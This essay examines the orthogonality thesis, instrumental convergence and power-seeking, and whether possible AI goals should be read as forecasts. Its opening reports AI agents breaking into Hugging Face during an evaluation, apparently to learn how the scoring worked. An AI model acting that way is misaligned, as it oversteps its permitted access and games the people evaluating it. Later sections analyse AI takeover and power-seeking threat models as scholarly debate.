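In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the scoring worked. The agents appear to have sought access as a means to something else, though we can't tell from one incident how common such behavior will be. In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026) criticizes how people have applied instrumental convergence to this attack and argues that its definition may be too murky to predict anything.

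### When power-seeking is the default

Tarsney makes the idea precise enough to test. In his model, an agent makes a series of choices, with chance events along the way, until it reaches one of a fixed set of outcomes. Each position makes certain *lotteries* available, each assigning a probability to every outcome. The agent chooses whatever gives it the highest expected utility, the average value it places on the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Its values are random. No outcome is more likely than another to be its favorite, almost any pattern of values could come up, and it always cares about something.

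In the simplest sense, one position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and some extra ones. Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. Suppose one door leads only to outcome A, while a second door lets the agent pick A or B. Leaving ties aside, half of all random agents prefer B, so they take the second door. The other half prefer A, which they can get through either door, so they choose at random. In total, three quarters take the second door.

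Survival roughly fits this description, because an agent that survives can still choose to do nothing and usually has other options as well. The result is stronger when a position improves the agent's options in every direction, as extra money or computing power might. A random agent will then choose that position with probability 1 and accept at least a small risk to get it.

Most real choices are less clear-cut, because each option opens some possibilities and closes others. Tarsney gives an example, shown here with ten outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other option lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to one quarter, leaving the other nine at one twelfth each. An agent that is easy to please values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0, while an agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and nine at 0.

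| Expected utility | Rule out one outcome | Boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The easy-to-please agent wants to rule out its one bad outcome, and the hard-to-please agent wants to make its one good outcome more likely. If we don't know which kind of agent it is, we can't say which option it will probably choose. Tarsney proves more generally that no ranking of every situation by power can reliably predict what random agents will tend to choose, unless we know more about how they got their values.

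The prediction is much firmer when an agent has a good chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position can be better than that, whatever the agent wants, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney adds two conditions: the agent's prospects without seeking power must not already be very good, and the downsides of seeking it must not be too large. The easy-to-please agent fails the first condition because it can already get a value of 1 by ruling out one outcome, so absolute power would add nothing.

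He thinks instrumental convergence may be of relatively little use in predicting what AIs will do if they instead live in a world like ours, where even the most powerful can't hope for anything like absolute power and trying to get more is risky. Gaining power also doesn't always mean taking it from others. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so meek that any of them could choose the toppings, so each has absolute power over the pizza. People or machines compete for power when they want different things and won't give way.

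### How much power, and which goals

These conditions make some of the skeptics' other arguments more important than the separation of intelligence from goals. Pinker also writes in his 2018 article that an AI without human cooperation would be an impotent "brain in a vat". He quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who points out that an AI that designs a faster chip still has to get it made, in plants that need huge amounts of energy and materials from all over the world. If this dependence keeps near-absolute power out of reach, the prediction that AIs will seek power becomes much weaker. Caplan can consistently accept that a paperclip maximizer would want to take over and, on the same grounds, deny that one would ever get a realistic chance.

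Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that each generation of OpenAI's GPT models has been more intelligent than the last, and that there is no good reason to expect progress to stop just short of human ability. He recalls a 2022 debate about whether larger models would overcome failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two. Pinker guessed that they wouldn't, but GPT-4 did the sum easily. This record is strong evidence against the view that AI will stay weak. It bears less on Naam's point, because a very intelligent machine would still need factories, although people might give it control of them.

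The other open question is what AIs will want. Tarsney allows that real AIs might predictably have values that make them disinclined to seek power. For example, an agent might dislike power-seeking in itself. If we knew nothing about an agent's values, this dislike would be no more likely than a liking for power-seeking, but developers can try to train an agent to have it.

People disagree about whether they would succeed, and Thorstad doubts the arguments that training will go badly wrong. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that even an AI with alien motives could follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. A superintelligent AI could have little reason to seize power if it were easy to please or strongly disliked taking control away from people. Zador and LeCun expect developers to be able to choose such goals, but Yudkowsky expects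 training to produce goals that nobody chose and that more power would help the AI achieve.

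## Why the thesis also means a benevolent superintelligence is possible

If almost any final goal can go with high intelligence, as the orthogonality thesis holds, then so can the goal of helping people. The thesis can sound like bad news because writers usually explain it with a superintelligence that only wants to make paperclips. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, described both kinds of superintelligence nine years before he named the thesis. He saw nothing implausible in one whose highest goal was to serve humanity and that had no desire to rebel, and he thought the paperclip maker was perfectly possible too.

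Armstrong's argument from oracles works just as well if the human-level AI that consults the oracle wants people to flourish. He also suggests starting with an AI that has the goals of a saintly human, then rewarding it for ever more saintly behavior.

### Yudkowsky's two propositions

Yudkowsky says the reason to discuss the thesis at all is that it is a key premise in two claims that matter for policy:

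- It is possible to build a nice AI.
- It is possible to fail when trying to build a nice AI, and if you do, the AI will not decide to be nice by itself.

Developers have reason to try to build a benevolent superintelligence, since they could succeed, and to do so carefully, since an AI given bad goals won't automatically correct them. Yudkowsky contrasts the thesis with "inevitabilist" views, on which an AI will end up with a certain goal whatever its designers do. One such view is that every AI will eventually care only about its own survival. Someone who believed that would have no reason to work on giving AI better goals, and neither would someone who expected every AI to become kind.

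Yudkowsky makes the hopeful claim on the condition that "nice" is definite enough that you could say how to be nice if someone paid you a billion dollars to do it, and that being nice involves something physically achievable. People disagree about what is good for them, so this condition isn't trivial to meet. But Bostrom points out in his 2003 paper that designers may not need a complete definition, because they could ask the superintelligence to estimate what we would conclude if we were more intelligent and had thought carefully for a very long time.

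Some current proposals depend on developers having this kind of choice. In an interview with Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill called the character that developers give AI models one of the most neglected influences on how the transition to superintelligence goes. If all sufficiently capable AIs ended up with the same character, efforts to shape AI character would have no lasting effect on the AIs themselves.

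### Why a good goal might last

The same reasoning that would keep a paperclip maximizer from becoming kind would lead a benevolent superintelligence to keep its good goals. Yudkowsky imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want people to die and can see that taking it would lead to deaths. Bostrom similarly argues that someone who tries to turn himself into a person who wants to hurt you is not your friend.

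Bostrom limits this argument to agents with a clearly identifiable top goal. Humans have many competing drives and may not have a top goal, so their goals can change. He saw this as a reason to build a superintelligence with an explicit goal. Developers now mostly train AI systems instead of writing goals into them, so it is less clear that the argument applies to these systems.

The argument also applies to bad goals, including ones that looked good when the designers chose them. Bostrom worried about a false utopia, a world that seems desirable now but has permanently lost something essential to human flourishing. He also worried that the builders might design a superintelligence to serve only themselves or whoever paid for it. The thesis allows for a machine perfectly loyal to a dictator as well as one that cares about everyone.

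### If every superintelligence ended up with the same goal

People who reject the thesis often hope that every superintelligence would discover the true morality and follow it. Armstrong (2012), in *Non-orthogonality implies uncontrollable superintelligence*, points out that if this is inevitable, a superintelligence's creators can't prevent it, so they can't control what the superintelligence will want.

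In his longer paper on the thesis, Armstrong uses the same consequence as a reason to doubt convergence. Designers with immoral goals would program their AI not to care about morality and do everything they could to keep its goals from drifting. An AI that was improving itself would also try to preserve its current goals. Convergence requires all of these efforts to fail, even when the designers anticipate the drift. Armstrong also quotes an online commenter who doubted that a chess computer would start feeding the hungry once it became good enough at chess.

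Several readers objected to the post. One said that people who expect convergence already accept that they couldn't control the result, and are glad they couldn't. That was roughly Yudkowsky's position in 1997. Armstrong replied that the argument was useful against philosophers who believe in objective morality but doubt that AI could become very powerful. He said he also knew quite a few people who believed both that superintelligences would converge on morality and that humans could control them, without noticing the conflict.

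Another reader thought the conclusion was true whether or not there is a true morality, because no one can control something much more intelligent than themselves. This is a good objection to the word "uncontrollable", but it doesn't refute the main point. Even if nobody can overrule a superintelligence once it is running, its designers might still be able to choose its goals beforehand, and convergence would remove that choice too.

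A third reader compared the post to saying that if all superintelligent oracles give the same answer to a question, their creators can't make them give a different one. That is true but uninteresting, since nobody wants an oracle that gives wrong answers. The comparison assumes that adopting the right goal is like getting the right answer. Someone else replied that they didn't expect they could build a working AI that thinks 1 + 1 = 3, but they could build AIs that use the same arithmetic for very different purposes. For example, a robot can use the same mapping software to rescue people or to hunt them.

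Designers might also have some influence even if goals converge. One commenter wanted to make sure that a superintelligence didn't destroy the Earth before it had worked out the true morality. Designers could also keep an AI below the level at which goals converge. Another commenter suggested that a paperclip maximizer would stop improving itself just below that threshold, although it would need to know where the threshold was. Armstrong similarly proposes, in a footnote, a closely linked society of AIs that are each below the threshold but highly capable together.

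Armstrong told one critic that his argument wasn't strong, just "kinda neat". The argument shows that anyone relying on convergence is depending entirely on which goal superintelligences converge on. It doesn't show that the thesis is true or that convergence would be bad.

Suppose, for illustration, that developers have a 30 percent chance of giving a superintelligence good goals, and that more research would raise that chance. If the thesis is false and all superintelligences converge on a single goal, the research makes no difference, and the chance of a good outcome is the chance that this goal is good for us. Someone should hope that the thesis is false if they put that chance at 60 percent, but true if they put it at 10 percent.

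### Whether the true morality would be good for us

Even a superintelligence that did what was objectively right might kill everyone. Olle Häggström's *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014) discusses an example from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Suppose the objectively right thing to do is to produce the greatest possible balance of pleasure over suffering. A superintelligence that did this might convert all the matter it could reach into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Human brains are not the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so we would probably all die.

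Häggström adds a bleaker version. Perhaps every conscious being experiences more suffering than pleasure, and evolution has made us overestimate our happiness. The best achievable balance of pleasure over suffering would then be zero, so the superintelligence would try to exterminate all conscious life.

Bostrom preferred a compromise that would set aside the Milky Way for humans and other animals and turn the other hundred billion or so galaxies into hedonium. He thought this was consistent with giving morality great weight. Häggström shares the preference but doubts that it is consistent with morality. The Milky Way might support 10^24 flourishing beings if set aside, but could support 10^45 even happier ones if turned into hedonium, so on this theory setting it aside would be worse than every other immoral act in history.

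The compromise is possible only if the thesis is true, or at least true enough for designers to choose a goal that isn't the morally best one. If every superintelligence adopted the true morality and that morality required hedonium everywhere, there would be no preserve. Häggström guesses that superintelligences wouldn't all discover and follow an objective morality, but he doesn't think anyone has ruled that out.

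### Christiano on how the thesis could fail

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought the thesis could fail in ways unrelated to morality. In a December 2015 comment on Yudkowsky's article about the thesis, Christiano (2015) thought Yudkowsky's 99 percent confidence in it was far too high. He took the thesis to mean that agents could be about equally efficient whatever their goals, and he could imagine several ways for that to be false. He wrote that most of the plausible ones would be "bad news, perhaps very bad news".

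He gave three examples, which survive in full in Yudkowsky's copy of the discussion:

1. **Self-spreading systems.** A powerful agent may contain many internal processes, some of which are good at multiplying themselves instead of serving the agent's overall goal. Suppressing them takes constant effort. An agent that simply wants to spread its own influence could make less effort and let its character change under competitive pressure.
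2. **Goals about inputs.** Some useful algorithms may work by optimizing the agent's own sensory signals. Redirecting them toward something in the outside world might use up a constant share of the agent's resources.
3. **Complex goals.** It may be impossible to build large, general-purpose machinery that works equally well for any goal. If the machinery itself has to reflect what the agent wants, complex goals will take at least slightly more work.

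These examples help explain Christiano's remark that "human values" seemed a much more likely casualty than "paperclips". Human values are complicated and concern the outside world, and an agent that held them would have to stop its own parts from pursuing something else. Paperclips are also in the outside world, but are much simpler to specify.

So the thesis could be false in a way that still allowed paperclip maximizers but ruled out, or put at a disadvantage, the machines we would want. In Christiano's examples, the limits that intelligence places on an AI's goals mostly exclude good goals, though people may assume such limits would exclude strange ones. Yudkowsky's article also attributes to Christiano the view that powerful AIs with limited resources might be able to keep only certain goals when they reflect on and retrain themselves, and that these might not include goals friendly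 to humans.

Christiano didn't think such a failure was the most likely outcome, and he expected a small loss of efficiency to be regrettable rather than catastrophic. He considered his examples less important than the general point that nobody really understood what was going on. The only argument for the thesis that he found robust was that agents with unlimited computing power could probably have any goal, which doesn't show how efficient real agents could be.

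### Goals that known methods can't reach

The claim that people can build a nice AI needs more than the orthogonality thesis, because the thesis also covers designs that no method available to humans would produce. Yudkowsky's article includes draft notes that fill this gap with two stronger claims:

- **Implementation dependence.** The methods of building AI that humans could use are varied enough to produce both AIs with the values we want and AIs without them.
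- **Value loadability.** At least one method that humans could use leaves them free to choose an advanced AI's goal.

He calls implementation dependence the core of the argument that getting AI's values right is both necessary and possible, but neither claim follows from the thesis.

Wei Dai described how this could happen in a comment on Armstrong's post. In this scenario, the only practical ways to build a superintelligence are to evolve one, or to copy the smartest humans into computers and let them modify themselves. Every attempt to build a general-purpose planner fails until a superintelligence already exists. The first superintelligence's goals would then depend on what those two methods could produce. That might turn out well if the copied humans were kind and stayed kind, but nobody would have been free to choose its goals.

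Many researchers nevertheless assume that the alignment problem has a solution. The forum post *What do you mean with alignment is solvable in principle* complains that they typically assert this in a single sentence, sometimes with a loose analogy, and seldom define their terms. The thesis supports part of the claim, that a suitable agent is possible, but it doesn't show that people could find that agent or recognize it if they did.

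Yudkowsky is confident that they could, given enough time. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he founded, he lists dozens of reasons to expect superintelligence to kill us, but says none of them makes safety impossible in principle. He thinks we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple ideas that really work.

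His analogy comes from the history of neural networks. For decades, most networks used a complicated function called a sigmoid to determine how strongly each artificial neuron responds, which made networks with many layers hard to train. Researchers later found that a much simpler function, max(*x*, 0), worked far better. It leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Anyone could have written it down earlier, but nobody knew to use it. Yudkowsky fears that we will build the first dangerous AI with the equivalent of sigmoids, and that we won't survive to try again.

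A recent argument about his book with Soares also concerns the difference between what is possible and what is likely. The forum post *The IABIED statement is not literally true*, which abbreviates the book's title, argues that people could build a superintelligence without everyone dying, and that this possibility is enough to contradict the book's central statement. It does not argue that this outcome is especially likely by default. One reader replied that countries in a nuclear war could fire all their missiles into the ocean, but that this possibility does not refute a warning that such a war would kill over a billion people.

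Showing that a good outcome is possible does little to weaken a forecast of a bad one. A better reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is to dispute how likely the bad outcome is. The essay *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but rejects Yudkowsky's argument that its probability is above 98 percent, and a review in Lawfare treats the difficulty of alignment as an open question.

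## How a claim about possible goals is misread as a forecast

A superintelligence could want nothing but paperclips, but that possibility gives us little reason to forecast that one will. Many people still read the orthogonality thesis as that forecast, seemingly through a few small steps that each look reasonable.

### The word "orthogonal"

In geometry, two lines are orthogonal if they meet at a right angle. Statisticians also use the word to mean "not correlated", which is how the top-voted answers on a popular question-and-answer site for statisticians explain it. They do so for a geometric reason. Suppose you measure the height and income of a hundred people, then subtract the average height from each height and the average income from each income. You can treat the hundred heights as one arrow in a hundred-dimensional space and the hundred incomes as another. The cosine of the angle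 between the arrows is the correlation coefficient, and the cosine of a right angle is zero, so the arrows are orthogonal exactly when height and income are uncorrelated.

Programmers, unlike statisticians, call two settings orthogonal if you can choose either one without restricting the other. In a word processor, font and type size are orthogonal because any font can appear at any size. They are still correlated in real documents, since people mostly use ornate fonts for large headings. Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal fits the programmers' meaning. But a reader who knows only the statisticians' meaning will take the thesis to mean that clever machines are no more likely to be kind than stupid ones.

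The statistical meaning is awkward here because correlation requires numbers, so you would have to score every goal on some scale, such as how well it would turn out for people. Suppose modest systems all score 5 out of 10, while half of the highly capable ones score 0 and the other half score 10. The average is 5 at both levels, so capability and score are uncorrelated. Yet half of the highly capable systems have disastrous goals, and none of the modest ones do. A lack of correlation is therefore a weaker claim than independence, which means that knowing a system's capability doesn't help you predict its goals.

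Even people who understand the thesis slip into the statistical meaning of "orthogonal". The commenter who corrected Aaronson's reading explained that intelligence and goals don't *have* to go together, then said that GPT-4 is "not strictly orthogonal" because it learned from human text. That second claim is about a correlation. How one system was trained doesn't affect whether an agent with a given goal is possible.

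### A graph with two axes

Bostrom also described intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", in a sentence that Armstrong quotes. This suggests a graph with intelligence along the bottom, goals up the side and a dot for every agent. A graph usually has its axes at right angles whatever the data look like, so the axes don't show where the dots are, though it is natural to imagine them spread evenly over the page. If you plot people's heights against their weights, for example, the dots form a sloping cloud, because taller people tend to be heavier.

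Weights have an order, but it isn't clear whether wanting to count grains of sand belongs above or below wanting to write symphonies on the goal axis. Whoever draws the graph also has to decide how much room each goal gets. If they give separate places to silver, copper and green paperclips but only one to human welfare, most of the graph will be paperclips. The room a goal takes up depends on how they divided up the goals, so it isn't evidence of what AIs will want.

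Taylor concluded that orthogonality was a bad metaphor. She also finds the wording in *Superintelligence* ambiguous, although it drops the axes.

### From "could have any goal" to "will have a random goal"

The last step comes from ordinary English. If a friend draws a card and tells you it could be any card in the pack, you will probably put the chance that it is the ace of spades at one in 52, because you know people shuffle cards. A pianist could also play any sequence of notes, but concertgoers don't expect a random one. To judge how likely a card or a sequence of notes is, you need to know something about how it is chosen.

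A reader can mistake even Armstrong's careful wording for a forecast. He writes that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on the final goals an agent could have. He probably means that high intelligence rules out very few goals, but a hurried reader could take him to mean that a highly intelligent agent is about equally likely to have any goal. He concludes that we cannot rely on an agent being moral just because it is superintelligent. That would be good advice even if 99 superintelligences in 100 were moral, because the exception might be disastrous.

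The phrase "not aligned by default" causes similar confusion. One forum commenter takes it to mean that a random AI is probably not aligned, but nobody builds a random AI. To a developer, "by default" more naturally means what happens if the company keeps using its usual methods. On that reading, the chance of a good result depends on those methods.

The mistake is easy to make because there are so many possible AI designs. Defenders of the thesis point out that this gives a claim of the form "at least one possible AI does this" many chances to be true. But the number of designs doesn't support a claim about the AI we should expect, because it doesn't show which designs people will choose. Yudkowsky says that the thesis implies nothing about what researchers would want to build, only that the range of possible designs includes both paperclip makers and nice AIs.

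### Two small polls

In 2022, a writer who suspected this misreading was common ran two small polls. The writer was mainly concerned about effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and accused some of them of switching between the weak claim and the strong one.

In the first poll, 14 of 16 respondents chose the answer that the thesis implies "no relationship", or at most an extremely weak one, between intelligence and terminal goals (another name for final goals). That sounds like the independence claim, but someone pointed out that respondents might have taken "no relationship" to mean that neither logically implies the other, which would describe the thesis fairly.

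The second poll used different wording, and 10 of 13 respondents chose options about what is theoretically possible. This poll was also flawed, because an early commenter said it was clearly false that there is *no* statistical relationship, which may have put people off choosing that answer.

The writer guessed that between 20 and 80 percent of effective altruists who knew the thesis took it to be the independence claim. A range that wide seems right for polls of 16 and 13 volunteers. The difference between the polls may be more informative than either result, because it suggests that many respondents had no firm view about which claim the thesis makes, so the wording or a single comment could push them toward either one.

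### Three published examples

The same writer pointed to three prominent examples of the misreading. They don't all hold up equally well.

The clearest example of this misreading is in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022). The paper compares spending on AI safety with spending on foods that need little sunlight, such as mushrooms, which could keep people alive after a nuclear war. Its introduction describes an AI that can do every human task at least as well as people can, states that the AI's goals "are essentially arbitrary", and cites Bostrom's 2012 paper.

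Bostrom's paper would support "could be" here, but not "are". A mathematician might use "arbitrary" to mean "whichever you choose", and on that reading the sentence is nearly right. Denkenberger and colleagues conclude from it that there is "a potentially serious risk", which is mild enough to follow either way. The sentence also has little influence on their results, because their estimates come from a separate model of AI risk. They find that resilient foods are probably the better use of money.

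MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) is a weaker example. He describes a single AI that designs better and better versions of itself until its abilities far exceed humanity's, and writes that "almost certainly, its aims would not be the same as humanity's aims". But he introduces this as the scenario most closely associated with Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, so he may be summarizing Bostrom's view. Extracts in the economist Robin Hanson's critique of the book, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), show that MacAskill then considers a broader range of scenarios, including slower progress and takeovers by many AIs.

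MacAskill's own forecast was much less gloomy. In an endnote, he put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI this century at around 3 percent. He put the chance of economic growth becoming faster than exponential at about 30 percent. Such growth would probably require very advanced AI, so he seems to have expected most futures with such AI to avoid a takeover. An AI could also have aims that differ from humanity's and still treat people well.

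The last example is a comment by Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. He asked why we should expect to hit the target unless we have a specific reason to think we will be "sampling" from an extremely tiny part of an enormous space. We would almost certainly miss if building an AI were like drawing a design at random. But developers are aiming at the target, which is a specific reason to expect better odds than chance, even if they could still fail. Miles's question assumes that AI development is something like a random draw. Some writers defend that premise with separate arguments, but it doesn't follow from Bostrom's definition.

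### Independence without alien goals

Even if the thesis did mean that goals are independent of intelligence, it wouldn't follow that AIs will have alien goals. Under Method C in the first section, 90 percent of systems were benevolent at every level of capability. If that figure were 99 percent, goals would still be independent of intelligence, but nearly all of them would be good. One harmful superintelligence could still make that world unsafe, but nobody would call the AIs' goals random. If the figure were 1 percent at every level, goals would be just as independent and nearly all of them would be bad.

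Independence between capability and goals could even be reassuring. If it held across all the AIs that people build, the goals of weaker systems would be representative of the goals of stronger ones, so someone who thought today's chatbots mostly had good goals should expect the same of superintelligences. Anyone who expects AIs to develop worse goals as they become more capable has to deny that capability and goals are independent.

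A forecast of random goals needs an even weighting as well, meaning that every goal is equally likely. Suppose there are a million possible final goals and ten of them are benign. With an even weighting, each goal has a probability of one in a million, and

P(benign) = 10 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/100,000.

The independence claim then extends this tiny probability to superintelligences. Suppose instead that developers' methods put 99 percent of the probability on the ten benign goals and spread the other 1 percent over the rest. All million goals are still possible, but P(benign) is now 0.99. The existence and independence claims can both be true under either weighting, so the pessimistic conclusion comes entirely from weighting the goals evenly.

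### Critics who make the opposite mistake

Some critics also read the thesis as a forecast, see that it would be a bad one for real AIs, and conclude that the thesis is false. One forum commenter argues that orthogonality "dissolves" once you specify what kind of intelligence you mean, such as a learning algorithm that reaches adult human level by absorbing human culture. Such an algorithm might well absorb human goals too. That could make paperclip maximizers very rare among systems of this kind, but it wouldn't make them impossible.

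Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel develops this argument much more fully in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. He takes the thesis to mean that a system's goals are independent of its knowledge and intelligence, and argues that this is wrong about both living things and large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

Heylighen's account of living things starts with natural selection. An animal that dislikes bitter tastes will spit out a bitter, poisonous berry before the poison can kill it. The dislike acts as a filter, preventing a mistake that natural selection would otherwise have eliminated by killing the animal. Evolution has produced many such filters. They affect what an animal notices and learns as well as what it wants, so its knowledge and values develop together.

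Heylighen argues that LLMs combine the two in another way. They learn from human writing to produce plausible continuations of a text, and human writers mostly express values that their readers accept. An LLM completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly say that it is wrong. He imagines asking an LLM to design a system that maximizes paperclip production. Even if the LLM knew how to turn biological tissue into paperclips, he says, the probability that it would suggest using human flesh is zero.

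Zero is too low, because developers also train LLMs by rewarding some of their behavior, and Heylighen describes how AI systems exploit loopholes in their rewards. But his argument gives some reason to expect LLMs to have fairly human values. This is a goal forecast, P(*g* | *m*), where *m* is training on human text. The forecast could be correct without contradicting the thesis, which requires only that for each goal, some possible agent of *some* design has it.

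Heylighen's conclusion includes an example that fits the thesis. He warns that if AIs could copy themselves without human help, those that copied themselves best would spread, and they might evolve values that conflict with ours and, for instance, compete with us for electricity. He thinks their intelligence could make them much more dangerous than a computer virus. So he accepts that an intelligent system could have values hostile to humans, and he disagrees with Bostrom mostly about which systems are likely to have them.

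Part of Heylighen's argument does bear on what is possible. He argues that an agent whose every decision served a single goal couldn't be highly intelligent, because it would have too many options to consider. If a chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are 30^60 possible sequences, or about 4 × 10^88, more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer using a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10^2000 forms. Any agent therefore has to ignore almost all its options, and he thinks it needs a large and varied set of values to know which ones matter.

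Chess is an awkward example for Heylighen, because a computer with no aim except to win beat the world champion in a match in 1997. It used shortcuts to judge which positions were promising, rather than examining every sequence of moves. Heylighen notes that such shortcuts tend to work for only one type of problem, and a machine acting in the wider world would need much more general ones. But judging what is relevant to a goal is different from judging that the goal is good. If Yudkowsky's rich aliens paid us for paperclips, we would use our ordinary sense of relevance to run the factories, whatever we thought of paperclips. To refute the thesis, Heylighen would have to show that no possible agent could want paperclips for their own sake and use the same skill to make them.

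## The charge of switching between a weak claim and a strong one

Reading the orthogonality thesis as a forecast may be an honest mistake, but some critics make a more serious accusation. They say people who worry about AI make a strong claim about what AIs will want, retreat to the weaker thesis when someone objects, and return to the strong claim once the objector has gone quiet.

The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named this pattern the motte-and-bailey in 2005, after a type of medieval castle. The bailey was a courtyard that people wanted to live in but couldn't easily defend. The motte was a mound with a tower on top, cramped but hard to attack, where they sheltered until the raiders left. In an argument, the bailey is the claim someone wants to make, and the motte is the duller one they can defend.

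Suppose someone tells you that AIs will almost certainly be hostile to us, and you ask why. They answer that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. You agree, and they carry on as if you had agreed that AIs will almost certainly be hostile.

### Possible, fairly likely and almost certain

The writer who ran the two polls about the thesis made this accusation in the same 2022 essay, and distinguished three claims:

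- **Unfriendly AI is possible.** Almost any goal can go with high intelligence, so an AI will not necessarily be friendly. This is the motte.
- **Unfriendly AI has a substantial chance.** People should therefore be cautious until they can be very confident that an AI will be friendly. The writer calls this the inner bailey and finds it plausible, but thinks it needs evidence of its own.
- **Unfriendly AI is almost certain.** Intelligence has almost nothing to do with goals, and only a tiny sliver of all goals are compatible with human survival. This is the outer bailey, which the writer considers much harder to defend.

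The last claim adds the tiny sliver to the independence claim, which isn't alarming on its own.

The writer's worry was practical, because effective altruists have to divide money between AI safety and other causes. Someone who slides from a 10 percent chance of hostile AI to a 99 percent chance will think the problem about ten times as pressing, without having learned anything. The writer had told several effective altruists about doubts over the level of risk, and they responded by paraphrasing Bostrom's line that intelligence and goals are orthogonal axes. That line illustrates the thesis but doesn't argue for it, and it has no bearing on how large the risk is.

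### The wording in Bostrom and Armstrong

The essay blames some of the confusion on Bostrom's and Armstrong's papers, though the writer doesn't think either of them meant to mislead anyone. The writer objects to the name "orthogonality", to Armstrong's phrase "extremely little constraint", and to his conclusion that we cannot rely on a superintelligence being moral. People rely on buses even though they might be late, so saying that you can't rely on a bus suggests that it is late quite often. Armstrong's arguments only show that a superintelligence could be immoral.

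The writer also thinks Armstrong chose a view that is too easy to refute. Armstrong argues against the claim that *all* superintelligences built by humans would share a small set of goals. Even if every premise on his list of what his opponents must believe were false, superintelligences might still mostly have similar goals, as humans do.

Bostrom points out that evolution gave humans motives such as loyalty to a group and concern for reputation, and that an artificial mind need not have any of them. The writer replies that our evolutionary history is evidence both for and against expecting AIs to have very different goals from ours. Every highly intelligent creature we know of evolved, so a different process might produce very different goals. But perhaps only evolution, or a close imitation of it, can produce high intelligence. If developers had to copy brains or simulate evolution, their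 AIs might have goals much like ours.

Bostrom also draws on David Hume's view that beliefs alone can't motivate anyone to act without some desire. He doesn't depend on Hume, and offers alternative assumptions, such as that a strong enough desire could move an agent to do anything. These arguments make it easier to believe that a clever machine could have a strange goal, but they don't show how often one would. The writer says that Robert Miles, in a popular video, treats belief in a link between intelligence and goals as a mistake and corrects it by explaining that facts alone don't imply what anyone ought to do. That rules out one way of guaranteeing a link, but not a correlation.

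The writer also doubts that the weak claim is completely safe. It could mean that nobody knows of a law connecting intelligence to goals, which is obviously true, or that no such law exists. The second reading could turn out to be false, since many physical laws would have seemed wildly unlikely before anyone discovered them. It's fair to say we can't be certain that there is no such law, but Armstrong's argument from oracles still makes one hard to believe in.

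The essay concludes that people should mention the thesis sparingly, if at all. Its complaints about wording are mostly convincing, but ambiguous wording doesn't prove that Bostrom inferred that something was likely because it was possible.

### Belrose's charge against *Superintelligence*

The AI researcher Nora Belrose accused Bostrom of switching between a weak claim and a strong one. *Deconstructing Bostrom's Classic Argument for AI Doom* (Belrose, 2024) introduced a recorded conversation about the orthogonality thesis with Lance Bush, a social psychologist and philosopher. In a comment below the announcement, Belrose wrote that Bostrom himself seemed to be using a motte-and-bailey. On her reading, chapters 7 and 8 of *Superintelligence* move from the possibility of bad goals to their probability. She found this damning because the book had changed many people's careers, including her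 own. She also argued that without this fallacy Bostrom would have had little need to mention the thesis, because it is such a weak claim.

Another commenter agreed with part of this. People do cite the thesis as if it showed that misaligned AI is likely, the commenter wrote, and this creates a motte-and-bailey in practice. But the commenter couldn't remember Bostrom or Yudkowsky doing so without further argument, and quoted the most relevant passage they could find, which comes from chapter 8. Its reasoning goes roughly as follows:

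1. The thesis suggests that we can't assume a superintelligence will have the values we associate with wisdom, such as concern for others.
2. With deliberate effort, people might be able to build one that values human welfare.
3. Building one that values only calculating the digits of pi is no less possible, and is technically a lot easier.
4. So if nobody makes a special effort, the first superintelligence may end up with a "random or reductionistic" goal of this kind.

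The fourth step sounds like a forecast, and its support comes from the claim that the pi machine is easier to build. Without that claim, the argument shows only that both kinds of machine are possible, which gives no reason to expect one over the other. The conclusion would still have support without the orthogonality thesis, because builders who make no special effort may well end up with whatever is easiest to build.

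The sentence's conclusion therefore depends mainly on the premise that simple goals are easier to build. The thesis only removes the hope that a machine would acquire good values just by becoming intelligent. So the commenter was right about the logic, and Belrose's charge doesn't hold for this passage.

Her complaint makes more sense as a description of how the passage reads. Bostrom puts his most important premise in an aside, next to a remark about what is possible, where a hurried reader could easily miss it. The commenter thought that Bostrom should have explicitly warned readers not to infer probability from possibility, and that he was partly to blame for the misreading.

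The premise that simple goals are easier to build may also be false. The commenter rejected it and expected Bostrom's arguments for it to be weak. It was more plausible when people imagined programmers writing a goal into a machine, because a programmer can define the digits of pi in a few lines but has no idea how to define human welfare. Now that developers train AI systems on huge amounts of human writing, it isn't obvious that a system whose only goal is to calculate pi would be easier to produce than one that values human welfare. One critic says Bostrom's book has aged badly because it mostly assumed hand-written values, though a defender replied that it also discusses machines that learn values. If the premise is false, Bostrom made a factual mistake, but showing that takes evidence about how people build AI, not just the observation that possibility doesn't imply probability.

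### Whether such a weak claim is worth making

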